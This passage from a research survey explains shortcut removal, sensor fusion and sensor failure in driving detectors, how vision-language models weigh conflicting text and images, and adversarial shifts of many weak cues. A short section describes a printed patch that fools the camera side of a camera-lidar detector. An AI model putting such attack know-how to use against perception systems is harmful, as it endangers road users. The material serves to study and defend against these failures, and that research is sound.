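Removing spurious features one at a time can make a model worse under some shifts. According to Alavi, Li and colleagues reported this in 2023 and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect. They described it as a model relying more on one shortcut when it is made to rely less on another, but Alavi shows that accuracy can fall even if the remaining cues keep the same relative influence.

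In Alavi's linear model with two classes, each cue has a fixed strength. The model answers correctly if the cues that indicate the right class have a greater total strength than those that indicate the wrong one. Suppose a bird's shape has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2, and the shape always indicates the right class.

| Shortcut removed | Total if only the background misleads | Total if both mislead |
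|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 |
| Watermark | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Background | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Removing the watermark makes the model fail when only the background is misleading, because the shape outweighed the background only with the watermark's help. Removing the background instead makes the model right in every case, even though it still uses the watermark. In general, for the model to be right in every case, the invariant cue must outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined.

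Alavi found the same pattern in a network trained on photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds, some with watermarks. Editing the training pictures so that the watermark no longer predicted the type of bird lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Removing the background cue instead lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy on the worst combination of misleading cues rose from 66.5% to 85.8% after removing the watermark cue, 93.4% after removing the background cue, and 98.2% after removing both.

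The ten-cue average in Lin and colleagues' example does not meet Alavi's condition, because six spurious cues can outweigh four invariant ones. It still does well because the six rarely point to the same wrong answer when they fail separately.

A weak shortcut might also reduce reliance on a strong one. *MiMu* (2025) suggests this as one reason models trained with both often perform somewhere between models trained with only one. But it leaves the effect of such interactions for further study.

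Removing a shortcut by editing images is risky if the edits also change the object. In the bird experiment, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other type in 5% of the edited pictures but kept the original label. When the edits removed only the background cue, these errors lowered worst-case accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark still predicted the labels of these pictures but the bird did not, so training made the network rely more on the watermark. When the edits removed both shortcuts, the network tolerated more of these errors.

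Automatic editing often leaves the shortcut in place. Edits by generative models rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On a standard bird benchmark, worst-case accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with these edits, and 94.0% with exact edits.

Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. Alavi gave the cat-versus-dog networks eight shortcuts and randomised them one at a time to see whether the answer changed. In three of the five training runs, this test found no shortcuts, because the other seven outweighed the randomised one. Measuring how much the network's score changed, even when its answer did not, revealed all eight.

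## Combining sensors and modalities

Sand in a scene can mislead both a network trained on blurred photographs and one trained on edges, because both inputs come from one camera. Sensors that respond to different physical signals are less likely to fail together. Researchers call each type of input a *modality*. Many self-driving cars carry both cameras, which record colour and brightness, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Darkness degrades photographs but hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light.

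Engineers can combine camera and lidar data at different stages. In *early fusion*, the car adds information from the image to the raw lidar points, for example by labelling each point with what the image shows there, and runs one detector on the result. In *late fusion*, separate camera and lidar detectors each list the objects they find, and the car merges the lists. In *intermediate fusion*, a separate network for each sensor, called an encoder, extracts features, and a shared network detects objects from the combined features.

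Late fusion can discard weak evidence. Suppose 10% of candidate locations contain a pedestrian, and each detector drops anything it rates below 50%. At one location, both detectors give a probability of 40%. Each sensor's evidence has raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6. If their errors are independent, together they raise the odds by a factor of 36, to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. Late fusion would miss a pedestrian there, while a network that combined the features could find it. But combining the features also gives a faulty sensor more ways to disturb the result.

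### Redundant and complementary information

A second sensor can repeat what the first one provides or add something new. *Information decomposition* separates these contributions. As *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets it out, the information that inputs X₁ and X₂ provide about a target Y is

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

while each input alone provides I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁ or I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂. R is redundant information, which either input can supply. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one input, and S is synergistic information, which appears only when both are present.

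Suppose a car needs to know whether something is blocking the lane and whether the traffic light is red. If the two facts are independent and each is true half the time, together they carry 2 bits of information. The camera shows both and the lidar shows only the obstacle, so 1 bit is redundant and 1 bit is unique to the camera. If the camera fails, the lidar still detects the obstacle, but the car can't tell whether the light is red. Whether the two sensors are correctly aligned is synergistic information, because neither sensor reveals it alone. In general, losing the second input removes U₂ + S, where U₂ is the information unique to that input and S is the synergistic information.

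These three equations contain four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) considers all distributions in which each input keeps its own relation to the target but the relation between the inputs may change. It treats the least informative of these as free of synergy and counts the extra information in the real data as S. The result describes the conditions under which the data were collected, so a large R does not show whether fog would remove the information from both sensors.

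### When joint training leaves an input unused

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that a network with two inputs often does worse than a network with only the better one, even though it could learn to ignore the other. They trained networks on 240,000 video clips to recognise 400 human actions. Accuracy was 72.6% with pictures alone, 19.7% with sound alone and 71.4% with both. Adding a third input describing the motion between frames lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

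The joint networks fitted the training clips better but did worse on new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of parameters and to different inputs overfitting at different rates. Their method, Gradient-Blending, gives each input its own classifier in addition to the joint one and weights the training losses in proportion to G/O², where G is the improvement on held-out clips and O is the growth in the gap between training and held-out loss. The formula resembles inverse-variance weighting, with overfitting in place of noise. The sound classifier received a weight of only 1.4%, yet accuracy with both inputs rose to 74.7%, with some of the largest gains for actions such as clapping and laughing.

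In *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest. Their networks have one branch per input, and the branches exchange information. To measure reliance, they replaced the information each branch received from the other with its average. When they did this in a network for recognising hand gestures, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy, while the depth branch lost only 1%. Networks that received the same input twice relied equally on both copies on average, which suggests that differences between the inputs cause much of the usual imbalance.

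Chance also affects which input a network learns to use. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) analyse a simplified network that adds the outputs of two encoders in *Modality Competition*. Early in training, the strength Γ of each learned feature grows at a rate proportional to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3, so a small lead widens quickly. For example, with q = 3 and equal growth constants, if two features start at 0.010 and 0.008, the weaker one reaches only 0.038 by the time the stronger one reaches 1. Gradient starvation then keeps the weaker input from catching up, as it can with two cues in one image.

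In this model, the joint network's error is roughly p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p is the probability that an input wins the competition and μ is the share of cases in which that input is ambiguous. If the inputs are ambiguous in 10% and 20% of cases and each wins half the time, the error is 15%. A network using only the better input would have an error of 10%, and one that used both could reduce it to 2% if the ambiguous cases were independent.

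The table compares results from Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. "Balanced" means Gradient-Blending in the first three rows. In the rest, it means a method by Wu and colleagues that speeds up learning from the neglected input. The figures are accuracies, except those for sound events, which are average precision.

| Task and inputs | Best single input | Joint | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
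| Human actions: pictures, sound | 72.6% | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| Sports: pictures, sound | 62.7% | 60.2% | 62.8% |
| Sound events: pictures, sound | 29.1% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| Digits: coloured image, grey image | 99.1% | 45.3% | 91.0% |
| 3D objects: front view, rear view | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Hand gestures: colour, depth | 77.6% | 79.8% | 80.2% |

Joint training did worse than the best single input in three of the six tasks. The digit task is a special case because colour indicated the digit in training but hardly at all in the test. The extra input therefore added a spurious cue, and even the balanced network did worse than one that received no colour input.

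Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. In *AIM* (2025), every balancing method tested beat plain joint training, and the paper's own method did so by 13.85 percentage points on clips of actors expressing emotions. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (November 2026) still described joint networks as frequently worse than networks that use only the best single input. *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested the remedies on classifying clips with sound and pictures, so gains in other tasks are less certain.

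### Speech in noise

Speech recognition is a favourable case for redundancy, because background noise corrupts the sound but doesn't affect video of the speaker's lips. The video also supplies some of the information that noise hides. "M" and "n" are easy to confuse by ear in a noisy room, but only "m" closes the lips. But "p" and "b" look alike, so lip-reading can't fully replace hearing.

In 2022, Bowen Shi, Wei-Ning Hsu and Abdelrahman Mohamed measured how much lip video improves speech recognition, using a network first trained on unlabelled video. Averaged over noisy conditions, the network got 25.8% of words wrong with sound alone and 5.8% with sound and lip video. The benefit should be largest in heavy noise, since in quiet conditions the sound already identifies nearly every word. Other people's voices are especially hard to handle with sound alone, because only the moving lips show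 which speaker to transcribe.

The separation would break down if one fault affected both inputs. For example, a poor video connection can garble the sound and freeze the picture at the same time, or delay one so the speaker's lips no longer match the words.

### Missing sensors

*Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that label every pixel of a simulated street scene. The models had trained with an ordinary camera, a depth sensor, lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The researchers then set the data from some sensors to zero to see how much the models depended on each one. Scores, out of 100, measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 25 classes.

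| Working sensors | Range of scores across the five models |
|---|---|
| All four | 66–68 |
| Camera and depth | 66–68 |
| Depth only | 51–58 |
| Camera only | 16–43 |
| Event camera only | 2–3 |
| Lidar only | 2–3 |

Liao and colleagues describe the lidar and event camera as relatively redundant, since removing them changes almost nothing. But lidar alone scores only 3, and it should score far more if it carried the same information as the depth sensor and the models used it. The models seem to have learned not to rely on lidar. They may also have failed because an input of zeros was unlike their training data. Training a model on lidar alone would show how much useful information lidar carries.

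The paper also says that one model, CMNeXt, relies too much on the ordinary camera. In the same results, its score falls from 66 to 51 without the camera and to 23 without the depth sensor, so it relies even more on depth.

One of the benchmark's measures assumes that each sensor fails independently with probability p, so a particular set of k failures among n sensors has probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). With p = 0.1, the camera and depth sensor fail together 1% of the time. If every failure had the same cause, they would fail together 10% of the time. When only those two fail, the models score no more than about 3 using the remaining lidar and event camera. A test that adds noise to all the sensors comes closer to simulating a shared cause. Heavy noise lowered the five models' scores to between 2 and 9, but none of them had trained on noisy data.

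### Damaged sensors and bad weather

A damaged sensor can be worse than a missing one. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that combine camera and lidar on real driving scenes with simulated faults. The baseline, BEVFusion, is trained with both sensors present. Essl and colleagues kept its encoders fixed and retrained the shared network on equal shares of camera-only, lidar-only and combined inputs, averaging the features when both sensors were present. They also report results for UniBEV, an earlier detector designed to handle missing sensors. The score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them.

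| Condition | BEVFusion | Mixed training | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| No camera | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| No lidar | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Lidar reduced from 32 beams to 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Severe fog | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sensors badly misaligned | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Mixed training almost eliminated the performance loss from a missing camera. The encoders had not changed, so BEVFusion's shared network must previously have failed to use lidar features that were good enough on their own. But the same training hardly helped with fog, sparse lidar or misalignment. UniBEV scored slightly lower with four lidar beams than with no lidar at all.

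The faults come from *MultiCorrupt*, a benchmark by Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which matches the fog in the camera images to the fog in the lidar data. In the most severe fog, visibility is about 50 metres. Essl and colleagues label their results "camera fog", so they may have fogged only the camera. If so, the result is even worse for their model, because it would have scored 0.70 by ignoring the camera.

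A second sensor adds information, but it also adds a way to fail, because the two sensors can be misaligned. Both can work properly but point in slightly different directions, so that the features of one car end up in two places.

How a detector combines its sensors also affects which faults it tolerates. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five detectors under ten kinds of fault. The most robust, CMT, keeps camera and lidar features separate for longer and was trained with one sensor missing at random. The second most robust, SparseFusion, detects objects in parallel branches that then exchange a little information. TransFusion first detects objects from the lidar data alone, so lidar faults hurt its performance badly even when the camera was working. The researchers did not vary one design choice at a time, so their explanations for these differences are plausible but not proved.

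Newer detectors do better on average. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average precision of 74.9 in normal conditions and 68.5 across 20 kinds of corruption. Its performance barely drops when lidar points are missing, but it remains weak in snow. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) handles damage to the camera, the lidar or both, but leaves cases with several kinds of damage at once to future work. Such cases can occur on a winter night, when darkness, snow and dirt on the lens combine.

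### Attacking one sensor

An attacker may need to fool only one of the sensors. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks that change only the camera input of a detector that also uses lidar. In one, a printed patch on a vehicle makes the detector miss that vehicle, even though the lidar still measures its shape and lidar usually contributes more to detection than the camera does.

A detector that combines lidar and camera may still fail when only the camera is attacked. Suppose it reports a vehicle when its total evidence is above zero, and the lidar normally contributes +3 and the camera +1. If a patch can push the camera's contribution down to −4, the total is −1 and the detector misses the vehicle. The attack works because the camera's contribution can be much larger in magnitude than it usually is. Limiting that contribution to between −2 and +2 would keep the total at +1 or higher,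 so the detector would still report the vehicle. The limit would also make the camera less useful when the lidar fails.

### What the remedies assume

*Modality dropout* removes whole inputs at random during training to prepare the network for losing a sensor completely. It works only if each encoder has learned something useful. In *SiMO*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated cars that share sensor data, counting a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. BEVFusion trained with modality dropout had an average precision of 81% with lidar and cameras, 72% with lidar alone and 0% with cameras alone.

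Wen and colleagues therefore train each encoder separately, freeze it, and then train the shared parts. They add the features together so that the detector receives the same kind of input whether one sensor or both are working. They introduce random dropping last. Their best version scored 95% with both sensors, 94% with lidar alone and 45% with cameras alone. When they trained the same design jointly from the start, random dropping lowered its score with both sensors from 94% to 11%. A comparable lidar-only system scored 96%, so in this test the cameras were useful only as a backup.

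This backup worked less well when the lidar was noisy than when it was missing. At the highest noise level, Wen and colleagues' system scored 43%, slightly below its score without lidar, while BEVFusion scored 55%. Wen and colleagues suggest that BEVFusion's convolutions smooth out noise, whereas their own system passes it on.

Weighting sensors by their estimated uncertainty is suited to partly damaged data, but only if the network can recognise the damage. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates reliability for the whole scene and for each possible object, then chooses the camera, the lidar or both for each object. Both estimates are useful because weather affects the whole scene, while a parked van may hide one pedestrian from one sensor. A sensor can still get a large weight when its data is clear but wrong. For example, fog can reflect laser pulses back to the lidar and look like a solid object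 nearby.

A car can also check whether its sensors agree. Suppose the camera's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 3 metres and the lidar's error is negligible. An alarm set at a difference of 9 metres would catch large faults, but noise alone would trigger it in 0.27% of comparisons. At ten independent comparisons per second, that is one false alarm about every 37 seconds for each object. Requiring the disagreement to last longer would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real fault.

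Checking whether two sensors agree misses faults that affect both in the same way. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar, both outputs show an empty road and the check finds no fault. When the sensors disagree, the check doesn't show which one is wrong. Radar could help in both cases because its longer waves pass through fog more easily, but its coarser picture makes it a poor substitute for the camera in identifying objects.

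## Vision-language models given conflicting text and images

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether vision-language models follow the text or the image when the two conflict.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked ten models questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They added text to each question that suggested a wrong answer, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table gives results for photographs. Its last column shows how often a model chose the text's answer over the picture's when the picture alone and the text alone had led it to different answers.

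| Model | Correct, picture only | Correct, with false text | Chose the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76% | 49% | 59% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". Instructions barely changed it. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the text's answer 14.2% of the time when told to focus on the picture and 16.8% when told to focus on the text. Input order also mattered, although it has no bearing on which source is right. Phi 3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the picture.

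Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, found that some models lean the other way. They tested six models from the LLaVA and Qwen families on questions such as the colour of a square, with a picture and a sentence that gave different colours. To make the picture harder, they hid part of the square or added other shapes. To make the text harder, they described the colour indirectly, as that of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured a model's uncertainty about each source by the entropy H of its answer when it had only that source, which is low when one answer gets nearly all the probability. The relative uncertainty

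ΔH = 2(H_text − H_picture) / (H_text + H_picture)

is positive when the text is harder for the model.

In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The value of ΔH at which a model followed each source half the time was below zero for the Qwen models, so they could follow the picture more often even when the text was somewhat easier. For the LLaVA models, it was near or above zero. A test with only easy text could therefore suggest that a model always follows text, even if it would follow the picture when the text was harder.

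### Adding up the evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tried to predict these choices from a model's response to each source alone. They used 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes. In one, the picture shows a green traffic light and the passage says the lights are red. They blurred the picture at six levels and replaced anywhere from none to all of the passage's words with random ones, which gave 36 combinations for each question. They tested four models whose weights anyone can download.

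Their measure of preference, s, is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the text's answer over the picture's. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the model favours the text. They predict it with

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀.

Here π₀ is the log-odds when the model is given only the question. The text evidence e_T is the change in log-odds from adding the passage, and the visual evidence e_V is the change from adding the picture instead. The picture usually supports the other answer, so e_V is usually negative. The weights β_T and β_V are the same for every question in a dataset. If both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence.

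In this formula, reliability affects the evidence and not the weights. Suppose a cue x has Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the target can only be a or b. The evidence for a over b is then (a − b)(x − (a + b)/2)/σ², so doubling the variance halves the evidence. An observer with both weights at 1 therefore gives a noisy cue less influence, as inverse-variance weighting does. A weight other than 1 means that a source has more or less influence in combination than it has alone.

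For Qwen3.5-4B on clear pictures and intact passages of real-world scenes, the average values are e_T = 4.77, e_V = −1.65 and π₀ = −0.10, and the fitted weights are β_T = 0.477 and β_V = 0.707. For a question with these average values,

s = 0.477 × 4.77 + 0.707 × (−1.65) − 0.10 = 2.27 − 1.17 − 0.10 = 1.00,

which gives the text's answer a probability of 73%. If blur removed all the visual evidence, this would rise to 90%. If random words halved the text evidence, it would fall to 47%.

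Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source and tested them on new questions with both sources degraded. The table gives R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
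| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, with an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

They conclude that the models combine the two sources instead of following the more confident one. The first and third rows differ by 0.22 to 0.35, but this comparison favours the third row because it has two fitted weights and the first has none. The first two rows, which both have no fitted weights, differ by only 0.03 to 0.11. A fairer comparison would also give fitted weights to the rule that follows the more confident source.

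The stronger evidence for the additive rule is that its weights transferred to other kinds of degradation. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the pictures and rewrote the passages to be less informative but still fluent. For example, a passage that named a skier's brand of skis became one about an icy slope. Weights from the first experiment predicted the new preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² differing by at most 0.021.

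These preferences don't always predict a model's final answer. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason before choosing between the two answers, the choice matched the sign of s in 75% to 82% of cases, excluding those where the choice depended on the order of the options.

### Little sign of rejection

People largely disregard one cue when it conflicts strongly with another. If the models did the same, the weight they give one source would depend on how strongly the other contradicts it. Adding the interaction term β_I·e_T·e_V, which allows for this, raised R² by at most 0.001. In a related test, a random forest, which can fit much more complicated patterns, raised R² by at most 0.015.

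This suggests that the models do not reject a source when the conflict is large, but Barua and colleagues did not set out to test for rejection. All their questions involved conflicts, so they could not compare the weights given to conflicting sources with those given to sources that agree. An experimenter also cannot increase the distance between answers such as "red" and "green" the way Girshick and Banks increased the difference in slant.

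### Why the text often wins

A model might follow the text because the text provides more evidence or because the model gives text evidence more weight, and the additive rule separates these two reasons. The table shows both ratios for clear pictures and intact passages, with the range across the three datasets.

| Model | Text evidence relative to visual evidence | Text weight relative to visual weight |
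|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4–2.7 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.4–3.8 | 0.96–1.27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4–2.9 | 0.56–0.68 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9–3.1 | 0.56–0.65 |

The text evidence was stronger on average in every case. Barua and colleagues expected this because the passage states its answer, while the model has to work out the answer from the picture. Qwen3.5-4B gives visual evidence more weight, but still follows the text on real-world scenes because the text evidence there is nearly three times as strong. On this account, "blind faith in text" comes mostly from stronger text evidence, and the weight a model gives each kind of evidence can increase or offset that effect.

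The weights also seem to change with model size. The ratio was close to 1 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.80 and 0.90 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3, so both larger models gave text relatively less weight. Deng and colleagues similarly found that text bias fell somewhat in larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

The models may still rely too much on text under this explanation. The text evidence, e_T, measures how much a passage shifts the model's output, not how much it should. A model that treated every caption as true would have a large e_T and could still have ordinary weights, so its over-reliance on text would show up in the evidence instead of the weights.

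Deng and colleagues' results suggest that some models rely too heavily on text. When the picture and the text led to different answers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text's answer 86.3% of the time if the text was true and 85.5% if it was false. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 87% and 83%. The picture could have helped these models tell true text from false, but they followed false text almost as often as true text.

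### Estimating the same quantity from two sources

Whether a model benefits from redundant cues is easier to test when both sources describe the same thing and there is a right answer. Ma, Wang and Fountas built such a test, BayesBench, and ran it on nine models (*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, 2025). The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image or both.

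Besides accuracy, BayesBench measures *efficiency* and *consistency*. Efficiency compares a model's error with the error from an inverse-variance weighted average of its own text-only and picture-only estimates. A value above 1 means that the model did better than this average. Consistency measures how a model responds to five changes that should make it rely more on what it expects from earlier trials, such as blurring the picture or showing more of those trials. The model gains a point each time it relies more on that expectation and loses one each time it relies less, so its score over three tasks can range from −15 to 15.

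Llama-4 Maverick was most accurate with both sources in all three tasks, and its efficiency was above 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o benefited from the second source in only two of the three tasks.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined text and pictures poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the picture alone, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If the two errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight for the picture is 0.01²/(0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. A weight of 10% would more than double the error, to about 0.022. Ma and colleagues found that the picture still influenced GPT-5 Mini's combined answers, so ignoring the picture would have made it more accurate.

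Yet GPT-5 Mini also had the highest total consistency score, at 11.9, compared with 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick. The two results are compatible because the score counts the direction of a change but not its size, and it measures reliance on earlier trials rather than the balance between text and picture. A model can therefore change its answers in the right direction in response to noise and still give its worse source too much weight.

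### Averaging or copying

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) also varied how precise the text was. Six models estimated a marker's position from a blurred picture and a sentence that gave a range of possible positions. The models gave the picture more weight when it became relatively more reliable, but the increase was only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, depending on the model.

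An average weight does not show how a model reached its answers. Between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range given in the text. Suppose the text says the marker is between 0.2 and 0.7 and the picture shows it near 0.55. Every position in the range fits the text equally well, so the answer should depend mostly on the picture, but a model that copies the midpoint answers 0.45. Xie and Alanwar point out that an average picture weight of 0.3 often means a model copies the text in most trials and reads the picture in the rest.

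When the text is wrong, copying it does more harm than averaging it with the picture. If the picture is right and the text is off by d, averaging with a weight of 0.7 on the text gives a squared error of (0.7d)², or 0.49d². Copying the text in 70% of trials and the picture in the rest gives a mean squared error of 0.7d².

This is consistent with Barua and colleagues' result. Their rule predicts how likely each answer is, so it can be accurate even if no single answer is a compromise. For example, a model that gives "red" a probability of 73% still has to answer "red" or "green".

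### Newer models and different tasks

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested whether models shift away from degraded text as much as from degraded pictures. In one experiment, the picture showed one written arithmetic problem and the text gave another. In another, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question.

On arithmetic, five of six small open-weight models moved away from degraded text more than from degraded pictures, while on charts all six moved away from degraded pictures more. The difference remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of degradation lowered accuracy, so the weight the models give to text and pictures may depend on the task. But accuracy is only a rough measure of how much evidence is left, and the two experiments differ in several ways.

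GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer commercial model, showed the same reversal. On arithmetic, degrading the text shifted its choices by 61 percentage points and degrading the picture by 32. On charts, degrading the picture had the larger effect, as it did for Gemini-3.5-Flash, which was tested only on charts. The chart result for these two models is partly a ceiling effect. Even with the chart lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the report's answer only 3.5% of the time and Gemini-3.5-Flash 14.4%, so degrading the report could hardly make them follow the chart more often. Neither showed blind faith in text on this task, although both moved sharply towards the report when the chart became hard to read.

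### Redundant instructions that a robot ignores

A model can also learn to ignore one source if the sources overlap during training. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the task. When they replaced the instruction with one for another task, the robot carried out the new task 97% of the time.

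In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects in training, so the scene also identified the task. The robot then followed a swapped instruction at most 1% of the time and almost always did the task that matched the scene. It did just as well when the instruction was gibberish. It tolerated gibberish because it had never relied on the instruction, so testing only with gibberish would mislead us into thinking it was robust.

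A second robot model, π₀.₅, still made some use of the instruction as well as the scene. When the two conflicted, it followed the instruction 28% of the time, did the task associated with the scene 30% of the time, and completed neither task the other 42% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to teach OpenVLA a new redundant cue. They took the training set in which only the instruction identified the task and added to every image a coloured square that also identified it. As in blocking in animals, the model did not learn to use the added cue, probably because it already followed instructions well enough to leave little training error.

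### When the confident source is wrong

Barua and colleagues treat neither answer as correct, so their experiment measures how models choose between sources, not how robust they are. Their rule would fit equally well whether following the text was right or wrong. Ghosh and colleagues likewise make a source harder to read without making it less true. They also require a single answer, so a model cannot report that the sources disagree.

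Responding to illegible input helps when a camera is out of focus or a scanned page is damaged, but not when a clear sentence is false. Under Barua and colleagues' rule, a false passage has as much influence as a true one if both move the model equally. A model that weights sources by its own confidence will therefore follow the wrong source whenever that source makes it more confident.

Training can help models distinguish true text from false text. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 29% to 71%, while its accuracy with true text fell from 92% to 88%. The training questions came from the same source as the test questions, which probably helped. On mathematical figures, accuracy averaged over the three kinds of text rose only from 41.0% to 41.6%.

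## Many weak cues under deliberate attack

A false sentence in a prompt misleads a model through a single source. Someone who can alter an image can instead change hundreds of weak cues slightly, so that none looks wrong by itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues analyse a simple model of this attack in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One strong cue equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak cues, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η = 0.1 and d = 900, the sign of a single weak cue matches the label 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so in familiar conditions its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong cue.

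If an attacker shifts every weak cue by 0.2 against the label, each cue's mean moves from 0.1y to −0.1y. Each cue still has the right sign 46% of the time, but their average is right only 0.1% of the time. If the direction of each shift were random instead, the shifts would mostly cancel and the average would be right 99.8% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the average for other numbers of cues and sizes of attack.

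| Weak cues | No shift | Random shifts of 0.2 | 0.05 against the label | 0.1 against the label | 0.2 against the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 46% |
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 69% | 50% | 16% |
| 900 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3,600 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% | under 0.1% |

Extra cues protect the average from random shifts and from attacks smaller than η, but they make it more likely to be wrong under larger attacks. With d cues, random shifts of 0.2 typically move the average by 0.2/√d, while coordinated shifts of the same size move it by the full 0.2. With 900 cues, coordinated shifts therefore move the average 30 times as far as random ones typically do.

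The noise in the weak cues was independent, so nothing in the training data would have suggested that they could fail together. The attacker makes them fail together by pushing them all in the same direction. Taking the median instead of the mean does not help, because all the cues share this error.

### Why the strong cue does not rescue the classifier

A classifier could combine the weak cues with the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can help. If the strong cue is right with probability p, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most

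pδ/(1 − p)

against an attacker who can shift each cue by 2η. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate in familiar conditions can be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

The first of these figures is easy to check. The strong cue is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can make errors in only 1%. It must therefore be right in at least 80% of the cases where the strong cue is wrong, which means letting the weak cues overrule it. After the attack, the weak cues look exactly as they would for the opposite label. In the 95% of cases where the strong cue is right, the weak cues now contradict it, and the classifier follows them at least 80% of the time. It is therefore right in at most 20% of these cases, or 19% of all cases. In the other 5%, all the cues indicate the wrong label.

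More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.2 cannot change the sign of a cue whose values are +1 and −1.

As in Moayeri and colleagues' analysis, the result depends on how we limit the attacker. Suppose we limit the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, instead of the shift in each cue. Cancelling the lean of the 900 weak cues takes a shift of 0.1 in each, a total size of 3, while erasing the strong cue takes a change of size 1. Under this limit, the average of the weak cues is harder to attack. Neither result applies directly to images, because there the limit is on changes to pixels, not cues.

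### Learning from fragile cues alone

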